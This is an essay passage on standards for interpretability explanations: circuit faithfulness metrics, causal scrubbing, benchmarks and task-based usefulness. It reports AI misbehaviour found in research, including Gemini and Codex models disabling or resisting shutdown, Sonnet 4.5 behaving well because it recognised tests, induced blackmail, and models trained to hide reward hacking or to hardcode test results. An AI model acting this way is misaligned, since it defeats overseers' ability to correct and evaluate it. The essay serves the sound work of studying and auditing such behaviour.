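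The debt rule matches the model's behaviour in 940 of 1,000 decisions, but this does not show that the model uses the rule. The model might instead count missed payments, which tend to rise with debt. The rule could still match as many decisions, but an applicant who followed it and paid off part of her debt might be refused again. To exclude this possibility, the analyst would have to find activity inside the model that tracks the ratio of debt to income, change it, and see whether the decision changes as the rule predicts.

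In most tests of this kind, researchers change the inside of the model, as explanatory faithfulness requires, but judge the result by its effect on the output.

### A circuit in GPT-2

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, finishes sentences that introduce two people and then mention one of them again. One such sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text.

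A person could solve it by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that they believe does roughly this. One group of heads detects that "John" has already appeared. A second group steers later heads away from "John", and a third copies the remaining name to the output. Other heads support these steps, and a few make the correct answer less likely.

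GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. Over 100,000 examples the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the activity of each head outside it with that head's average activity on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated.

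Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the full model and F(C) the average for the circuit. The circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

Wang and colleagues show with a hypothetical model why this is not enough. The model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either of them works. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness and stop, having missed half the mechanism. They therefore add a test of completeness, which removes the same set of parts, K, from both the circuit and the model. For every K within the circuit,

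|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K means the circuit without K. If K is the whole of C₁, the researcher's circuit is now empty, while the model still works through C₂, and the large gap reveals the omission.

GPT-2 has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. They added eight of these backups to the circuit.

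They could not test every K, since 26 heads have about 67 million combinations. Removing random sets, or whole groups of heads with the same role, produced only small gaps. They then searched for damaging sets by adding one part at a time to widen the gap. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score, so the circuit is seriously incomplete by this test.

The last criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For every part v, there should be some set K for which

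|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In the hypothetical model, removing a part of C₁ has no effect until C₂ is gone, so K has to remove C₂ first. Every part of the GPT-2 circuit made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the original score for some K, though a part that contributes 1 per cent is not obviously worth a reader's attention.

Two circuits can rank differently on the three criteria. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct answer. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so an analyst who looked at faithfulness alone would prefer it. Random removals easily showed that it was less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the deliberate search.

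The researchers also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on repetition, a second mention of Mary should confuse it. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent without them. An extra mention of John instead gave 0.4 per cent, so the longer text did not cause the increase. This is good evidence that repetition matters, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

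They set no passing mark for any of the criteria. They published the circuit as an advance and said it failed the hardest tests.

### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the model matter, but an explanation usually also includes claims about what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test both. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The researcher then replaces the model's internal activity in every way that should not harm its performance if the hypothesis is true.

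In Redwood Research's example, a model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second number in the same way, and part D checks whether A or B found one. The third number and part C are irrelevant. The test of one input goes like this:

1. Run the model on (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4). This should be harmless, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
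3. Replace B's activity with its activity on some other input whose second number is greater than 3.
4. Replace C's activity with its activity on any input at all.
5. Let D compute its result from these replacements, and compare the model's accuracy with what it was before.

If A really checks whether the first number is greater than 6, the second step changes its answer from no to yes, and over many such runs the model gets worse. Redwood Research reports the result as the percentage of performance recovered,

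100 × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L is the loss, a measure of error. A score of 100 means that the replacements did no harm on average. A score of 0 means that the model did as badly as if someone had shuffled the correct answers.

For the lender, the hypothesis might be that the model's decision depends only on whether debt exceeds 40 per cent of income. The tester could take a self-employed applicant whom the model approved with debt at 50 per cent of income, and swap in the activity from a salaried applicant with the same ratio. If the decision changed to a refusal, the hypothesis would be incomplete.

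Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that judges whether brackets are correctly paired. Two hypotheses about some of its steps recovered 84 and 88 per cent of its performance, and a more detailed hypothesis that combined them recovered 72 per cent. The researchers also studied how a small language model continues a repeated pattern, for example by predicting B after A when "A B" appeared earlier. The standard account recovered 35 per cent of performance, and a revised account that allowed information to travel by more routes recovered 86 per cent.

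The drop from 88 to 72 shows a problem with using the score as a threshold. A detailed hypothesis permits more replacements than a vague one, so it has more chances to fail. An analyst who must reach 85 per cent could get there by claiming less. The lender would have to specify both how detailed the explanation must be and what it must score.

A high score is also only provisional evidence. The method cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and a hypothesis can pass even if it omits a part of the model that suppresses another part. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add the details that most change a hypothesis's score, which would expose some of these omissions.

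A researcher who helped develop the method later wrote in a comment that he most regretted thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95 per cent, but he didn't know whether the lower scores his team obtained meant that an explanation was mostly right or nearly useless. Another commenter worried that the method was too strict. The first researcher also suspected that few others had adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad, which is a reason for someone other than the analyst to choose the test.

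### How the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the GPT-2 circuit and found that its score of 87 per cent depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues had measured it. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name.

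They varied several details of the test:

- Cutting individual connections between components, instead of neutralising whole components, raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activity with activity from a random other sentence, instead of an average, generally lowered it.
- Neutralising components at every position in the sentence, instead of only outside the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered it.
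- The circuit did better when the sentence named Mary second ("John and Mary … John") than when it named her first.

The circuit's score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100 per cent, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

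Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. Some choices of method do have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, the test should cut connections at those positions. The GPT-2 circuit is described this way, and its median score on this test was well over 100 per cent, which Miller and colleagues found concerning.

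Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Setting a component's activity to zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the activity with its average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the information about which name it should be. A circuit therefore has to explain more to pass the first test than to pass the second. Neutralising a component is called ablation, and Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation partly determines the task".

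Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny models that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. In one model, one connection carried only information about each character's position. Setting it to zero destroyed that information, so the circuit needed the connection. Replacing its activity with activity from another input changed nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but they had been scored against the circuit that is correct for zeroing. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that is correct for the kind of replacement they used, all three found it perfectly.

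A threshold of 85 per cent therefore means little until researchers agree on the test. The scores can still be useful, since laboratories in other sciences also have to agree on a procedure before they can compare measurements.

### Fixing the test

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to supply such a procedure. Their benchmark fixes four tasks, five models and the alternative inputs from which testers take replacement activity, and keeps one set of test questions private. It scores a circuit C of a network N by

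f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component neutralised. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the network, and 0 means that it does no better than the neutralised network.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted to find the parts that help a model perform a task, and others wanted every part that affects the task, including harmful ones. The benchmark therefore has two measures. Both consider circuits of many sizes, where k is the proportion of the network's connections in the circuit:

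CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is zero. If an analyst leaves out the heads that push GPT-2 towards the wrong name, f may rise to 1.2. That improves CPR but worsens CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CMD is the better measure for someone who wants to know what the model does, including its mistakes.

By these measures, methods that estimate each component's effect, or that learn which components to keep, found the best circuits. In separate tests, Mueller and colleagues looked for where models represent particular concepts. Sparse autoencoders are trained tools that split a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In these tests, their features did no better than the model's ordinary units.

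*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further improvements from a competition on the benchmark. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable, which suggests that a single search picks up some components by accident.

The benchmark ranks methods but provides no criterion for when to stop. Mueller and colleagues averaged over circuit sizes so that the ranking would not depend on a choice of cut-off. An analyst could still use the underlying curve to choose a cut-off, for example by taking the smallest circuit whose f is between 0.95 and 1.05, but she would have to justify those bounds herself.

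A fixed test also doesn't show that a circuit will score similarly on slightly different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on one version of the indirect-object task and scored them on others. One circuit, found on ordinary sentences about two people, scored 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 when the sentences contained filler text, and −0.62 when they mentioned three people. These circuits were poor from the start, so a better one might vary less.

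### Where a threshold could come from

Statistical tests offer one kind of cut-off. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies formal tests to six published circuits to check whether each preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. A circuit for completing the documentation of computer code passed the minimality test. Two of the six approximated the model about as well with 20 per cent of their connections removed, so they were larger than necessary. A significance test can show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but a lender also needs to know whether the gap is large enough to matter.

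Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, come closer to a stopping rule. They look for the least complex explanation that is faithful up to a "user-specified threshold". For each component f of the model, let f* be the version that someone could rebuild from the explanation alone. The rule is

d(f, f*) ≤ ε for every f,

where d measures the difference and ε is the largest error the user will tolerate. Like Simon's rule for several goals, this requires every component to pass. The user can also choose the inputs on which to measure d, and so insist on accuracy where it matters most. But the theory leaves both ε and those inputs to her.

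A proposal on an online forum does include a numerical standard. Its author thinks mechanistic interpretability will probably be useful only if it achieves very ambitious goals. He wants researchers to be able to take a random part of a model and almost always understand it well enough to account for 90 per cent of the "bits of optimization" that training applied to it. Roughly, someone who understood a whole model this well could build a system that performed as well as the original would have with 90 per cent of its training computation.

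This is far stricter than explaining 90 per cent of performance, because the last improvements in a model take most of the computation. If, for example, a model's loss were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used in training, a model trained with 10 per cent less computation would have a loss only about 0.5 per cent higher. With 90 per cent less, the loss would be only about 12 per cent higher. The proposal's author thinks his standard would require explaining well above 99 per cent of the loss. He estimates that one well-known study of how an image model detects curves explained about 50 per cent of the loss, but probably well under 10 per cent of the bits.

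The random selection matters as much as the number. Researchers usually publish explanations of the parts they managed to explain, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their attribution graphs. An explanation of a randomly chosen part is better evidence about the rest of the model.

The 90 per cent figure is a judgement, and nobody has derived it from the harm that the unexplained tenth could do. The proposal assumes that the missing bits are not predictably more important than the others, which might be false if a model had a rare but dangerous behaviour. Its author also expects the full explanation of a trillion-parameter model to fill at least 200,000 pages, which would take one person more than five years to read at 100 pages a day. Researchers who met this standard would probably have to accept that no one person understands the whole explanation.

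### Several virtues instead of one score

Scientists rarely choose a theory by one number. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science for "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Before comparing explanations on these virtues, they require a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. The debt rule makes such predictions but traces no causes inside the model, so it would not qualify however often it was right.

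Their virtues include these:

| Virtue | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fit with the data used to make the explanation | Probability of those data if the explanation is true |
| Fruitfulness | Fit with data that were not available then | Probability of the new data if the explanation is true |
| Simplicity | Economy | Number of things assumed, length in bits, or length of the shortest program that produces the explanation |
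| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve it | Local maximum of log(accuracy) minus complexity |
| Co-explanation | It connects many observations | Log-probability of the data together, minus the sum for each observation alone |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks | A judgement |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They find that circuit explanations are accurate but do poorly at connecting different behaviours, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time. Explanations from sparse autoencoders can be too easy to vary, because a researcher may keep adding features without a clear reason. They rate compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a formal guarantee about a model's performance, as promising on many of the virtues they assess.

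An analyst can use the framework to choose between two explanations, but could always go on to look for a third. The analyst could turn the framework into a stopping rule by setting a minimum for each virtue, as Simon did for salary and climate. But the virtues can conflict, as accuracy often does with simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that even faithfulness, completeness and minimality cannot always be satisfied together. An analyst who sets every minimum high may therefore never be able to stop.

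Being hard to vary suggests another rule, which is to stop when no small addition is worth its length. The debt rule shows how this could work, using only its agreement with the model's decisions. Suppose the rule gives each of its predictions a 94 per cent chance of being right. Given the rule, recording the model's 1,000 decisions takes

−(940 log₂ 0.94 + 60 log₂ 0.06) ≈ 327 bits.

If the analyst adds that the rule is right for 55 per cent of self-employed applicants and about 98 per cent of the others, the total falls by 118 bits, to about 209. At ten bits a word, the addition is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 12 words. Self-employed applicants account for 99 of the remaining bits, so a further clause that perfectly predicted the decisions on their applications would be worthwhile only if it took no more than about ten words.

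This calculation does not need an arbitrary pass mark, but its answer depends on the number of decisions. With a million applications in the same proportions, predicting the self-employed perfectly would save about 99,000 bits and justify thousands of words. The analyst would therefore have to choose how many decisions the explanation is meant to cover. A local maximum also shows only that small changes to the explanation would not improve it. A completely different explanation, perhaps one based on missed payments, could still be better.

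### What an average can hide

Most of these scores are averages, so they can hide failures in a small group, as the debt rule's overall score does for the self-employed. If only 1 per cent of applicants were self-employed, the rule could disagree with the model on every one of them and still match it on about 97 per cent of all applications.

Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the GPT-2 circuit, which reproduces the model's behaviour well on average but not on many individual prompts. Very high scores on some prompts offset very low scores on others. They recommend that researchers report the worst case as well as the average, and think a good circuit's scores should vary little.

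Defenders of testing can therefore answer the objection by changing the measure. If the lender required 90 per cent agreement in every group, the debt rule would fail. A single worst case is less useful as a threshold, because some prompts gave the GPT-2 circuit scores of tens of thousands of per cent. This was presumably because the full model barely preferred either name, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero.

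Minimum scores for groups protect only the groups someone thought to check. Madsen and colleagues describe a hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer but accepted only candidates with programming experience. Comparing results for men and women, or for any other legally protected group, would not have revealed this. The lender could instead search its data for groups where the rule and the model disagree most, much as Wang and colleagues searched for damaging combinations of heads after random ones had shown nothing wrong.

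Such a search will also turn up groups that look bad by chance, so the analyst should check each of them on new applications. Estimates for small groups are also less precise. If the rule matches the model for 55 of 100 self-employed applicants, the true rate of agreement is probably between 45 and 65 per cent, clearly below a threshold of 90. If it matches for 5 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. The lender would know that the rule was unreliable for that group, but would need more cases to say how unreliable.

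## The view that usefulness for a task decides

An explanation could match the lender's model in every group of applicants and still not help anyone find a wrongful refusal. Some researchers would say that such an explanation is not good enough, because people want explanations to do something with them. On their view, an explanation is good enough when people who use it do the job better than people who use an alternative that takes less work. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted to test explanations on real tasks, but their baseline was an explanation from a human. On the usefulness view, the alternative can be any method that does the job, including one that explains nothing.

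### Alice and Bob

In 2015 users discovered that an image-recognition service from Google often labelled black people as gorillas. Stephen Casper bases a parable on this in *EIS II*, part of a series of posts about interpretability for engineers. Alice, a very skilled interpretability researcher, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices how few black people are in the training data and suggests retraining on more representative data. This mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

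Casper concludes that engineers should judge interpretability by the same standard as any other way of learning about or repairing a model. A test score, an input that makes the model fail, a known bias in the data and a circuit are all worth having if they help with the problem. He quotes Krishnan, who argued in 2020 that people who focus on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. Barez, Haklay and colleagues propose a similar criterion, actionability. They would judge interpretability research by how far its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field, and by whether anyone has validated them.

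The parable is not evidence of how often someone like Bob does better, since Casper chose the ending. He acknowledges that Alice's work might lead to more useful insights later. One reader of his post compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every way except theoretical promise, and suggested treating young technologies gently.

Another reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the service from labelling anything as a gorilla. This takes less work than Bob's solution and works perfectly if the task is to prevent the offensive label, but it achieves nothing if the task is to recognise people correctly. Anyone who judges whether an explanation is good enough by its usefulness for a task therefore has to define the task carefully.

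### How to choose a task

The most detailed version of this view comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 the team announced that it had changed its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports the team's disappointment with the progress of such ambitious work, both its own and others'. The team thinks interpretability's successes so far came from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding is still far out of reach and unnecessary for making advanced AI safe.

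The researchers now begin with the goal they ultimately care about, which they call a North Star. One example is stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. Here, they could take a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to suppress that effect. They judge a proxy task by whether succeeding at it would make them more confident of progress towards the North Star.

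A proxy task can test understanding. For example, an analyst might use her explanation to predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving its user, and then try that change. The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour rather than other interpretability concepts. Researchers might show that a feature has causal effects and seems to represent awareness of being tested. The team considers this weaker evidence than showing that steering a model against that awareness makes it blackmail people more often.

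Once they have a task, the researchers try simple methods first, because they think people in their field, including themselves, are biased towards fancy techniques. In one investigation they describe, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems when a message warned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote out before acting, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction had priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

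The team stopped there without learning how the model computed its decision. They had wanted to know whether its behaviour had a benign explanation, and testing the new prompt settled that. The answer may not apply to other models. The team notes that the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

For projects that start from curiosity rather than a task, the Google DeepMind team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a task on which their insights make a difference. If they can't find one, they recommend moving on, or extending the project once for another fixed period. Simon's searcher also sets a period in advance, but he lowers his standard if the period ends without success, while the team keeps its standard and changes the project.

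Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses tasks later in the process. In one project, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a model's assistant persona is, without a clear objective, before they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the persona. They waited until then to run objective tests, such as whether strengthening that activity makes a model harder to manipulate. Lindsey finds such tests useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during the research. Google DeepMind's team thinks his group can work this way because it has good judgement and early access to new models. Both teams agree that the finished explanation should pass a test on a task.

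### Steering a model that recognised tests

Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that they could add or subtract to change its behaviour. They made it by comparing the model's activity on two contrasting prompts, one related to testing. When they subtracted the vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, although the field had put far more effort into them.

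The result mattered for an actual release, and the researchers achieved it without knowing much about what was happening inside the model. But the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened, but considers it an important alternative to rule out.

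The example also shows how hard it can be to choose a measure. If the researchers had adjusted the vector until misbehaviour appeared, the 8 per cent would not have been evidence about the original model. They could instead have checked whether the model stopped mentioning that it was in a test, but several vectors achieved this without producing any blackmail, so that check alone could not have shown which vector to use.

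### Sparse autoencoders against a simple classifier

Google DeepMind's change of direction was partly due to an experiment from earlier in 2025. Researchers had usually judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activity from a few features. The team found it hard to say how much a better but still imperfect score mattered. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested the features on a practical task, detecting prompts that ask for something harmful.

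They compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. If a is the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at some point, the probe calculates

score = w · a + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score means that the prompt is probably harmful. The rival classifier worked in the same way, but used only a few of the autoencoder's features in place of a.

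The researchers trained both on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different collections. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. The researchers expected a classifier with few features to do better on these unfamiliar prompts because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

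The linear probe instead did better on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those it had learned from and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A classifier with only one feature could not even fit the training data. One with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Linear probes also did slightly worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, so the autoencoder was losing some relevant information.

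*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion after it found no combination of sparse autoencoders and standard methods that consistently beat combinations of standard methods alone. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. The same concern applies to the tests in the previous section, since an explanation can match a model more closely without becoming more useful.

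However, one task cannot settle whether a method is useful. An autoencoder's features contain no information that isn't already in the model's activity, so a linear probe with plenty of labelled examples may be close to the best tool for this task. Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the probe. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at a different task, steering.

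The comparison also left out something the autoencoders had done well. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a correction that the autoencoder had helped them make. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could reveal similar faults. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders but still uses them to look for unexpected things.

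### Finding a hidden goal

Searching for an unknown flaw seems to require more understanding than classifying prompts. In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw or goal into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing what its developers want. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found it.

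The experiment shows that investigators can sometimes find a goal that a model conceals, but it is less clear that they did so by understanding the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind, who admire the experiment, note that the investigators' dataset included some of the documents used to plant the goal. These documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. An auditor of a real model could not count on finding documents that describe its flaw.

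Four teams are also too few for comparing methods, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the investigators with an AI agent. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated it and others on fictional documents that described it. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others, which produced 56 models in total.

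The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. The researchers gave it one additional tool at a time and, at the end of each investigation, asked for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if a language model judged any of the guesses correct. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

The most successful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. In text completion, the model under investigation continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, someone else writes the first words of its answer. None of these tools needs access to the model's internal activity.

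| Tool, in addition to chat | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 per cent |
| Text completion, with a second model | 58.0 per cent |
| User sampling, with a second model | 53.2 per cent |
| Prefilling, with a second model | 51.6 per cent |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 per cent |

Tools that use a model's internals helped only with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models with the stronger training.

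Even where an internal tool helps, a simpler one may help more. One model's answers were sceptical about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. With prefilling and a second model, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

### Informative tools that do not help

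Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence but didn't help the agent. They call this a tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model passed the tests for impossible programming problems by writing the expected results directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a useful clue, features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and failed to find the behaviour.

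In other cases the agent hardly used a tool, or the tool distracted it. In two thirds of the investigations that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never tried it. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the agent then spent time on these false leads.

These results support testing an explanation together with whoever will use it. The autoencoder's features did not help the agent, although someone who looked only at the features might reasonably call them a good explanation of the cheating model. But the agent may have caused the failure, since Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools well.

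The scoring was also generous. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one has not shown that it can tell which is right, and a company would have to investigate all ten before repairing its model.

### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activity. This could give an advantage to tools that read the activity. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to check for signs of the planting. In one, researchers give maths problems to the altered model and the original, and test whether a classifier can tell their written reasoning apart. If the altered model is perfectly natural, the classifier will be right only half the time. In another, they check whether differences in activity between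 the two models correspond to words that reveal the planted behaviour.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by studying behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran existing models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with users. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in the responses and edited the prompts to find its cause.

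For example, Google's model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns numbers outside the range that its labels suggest, but Gemma's descriptions followed the labels in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the labels a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read internal activity: a sparse autoencoder, a tool that answered questions about the activity, and one that described it in words. All three kinds had helped in earlier auditing games. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points,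 and as false if the change was no more than 15 points.

The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same with agents from OpenAI and Google, and after the researchers had another AI model spend a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools. The tools changed the agent's answers, but they revealed something useful in some cases and missed what was relevant or misled the agent in others. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked the two as cause and effect. The tool that wrote descriptions made this link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit had changed the behaviour.

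This is the best evidence so far that success in auditing games may not carry over to natural behaviour, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues gave the agent a specific claim to judge, whereas an auditor has to think of one, so a tool that suggests new possibilities could help an auditor without improving the agent's predictions. The researchers also excluded patching and steering, because an agent that could change the model's activity might come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

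### Success without understanding

The linear probe detects harmful prompts almost perfectly, but nobody who uses it learns how the model represents harm. By the standard of usefulness, there is nothing more to do. Google DeepMind's researchers accept this, and describe steering Sonnet 4.5 as a use of the model's internals rather than interpretability. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect harmful prompts. But while the result shows that the probe is good enough for that task, it doesn't show whether anyone has a good explanation.

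*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that research that pursues a score on a task eventually crowds out the attempt to understand the model. Its example is a tool that describes a model's activity in words. Users cannot trace which part of the activity led to a particular description, and the tool may report thoughts that the model did not have. Karvonen and colleagues tested a tool of this kind, among others, and their results give this worry some support.

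In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He accepts that less ambitious approaches may have more immediate value, but argues that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. A reader of Google DeepMind's post similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and disagrees mainly about how many. It does not say whether someone who finds a useful method should keep trying to explain why it works.

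Marks replies more directly that success on a practical task is itself evidence of understanding. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he worries that an insight into a model may be an illusion, or may be true but unimportant. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and an insight that solves a problem is less likely to be trivial. He therefore wants researchers to show that they can use interpretability to do something that nobody with the same data and access to the model can do without it.

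The value of this evidence depends on how easily someone could succeed without the insight. Let U mean that the researchers' account of the model is right, and S that their method succeeds. By Bayes' theorem, success multiplies the odds that the account is right by

P(S | U) / P(S | not U).

Suppose the method would succeed 90 per cent of the time if the account were right and 30 per cent of the time if it were wrong. Success then triples the odds that the account is right. If the method would succeed 80 per cent of the time even with a wrong account, success multiplies those odds by only 1.125. Comparing the method with simple alternatives helps researchers tell which case they are in, so the comparison matters even to people who care only about understanding.

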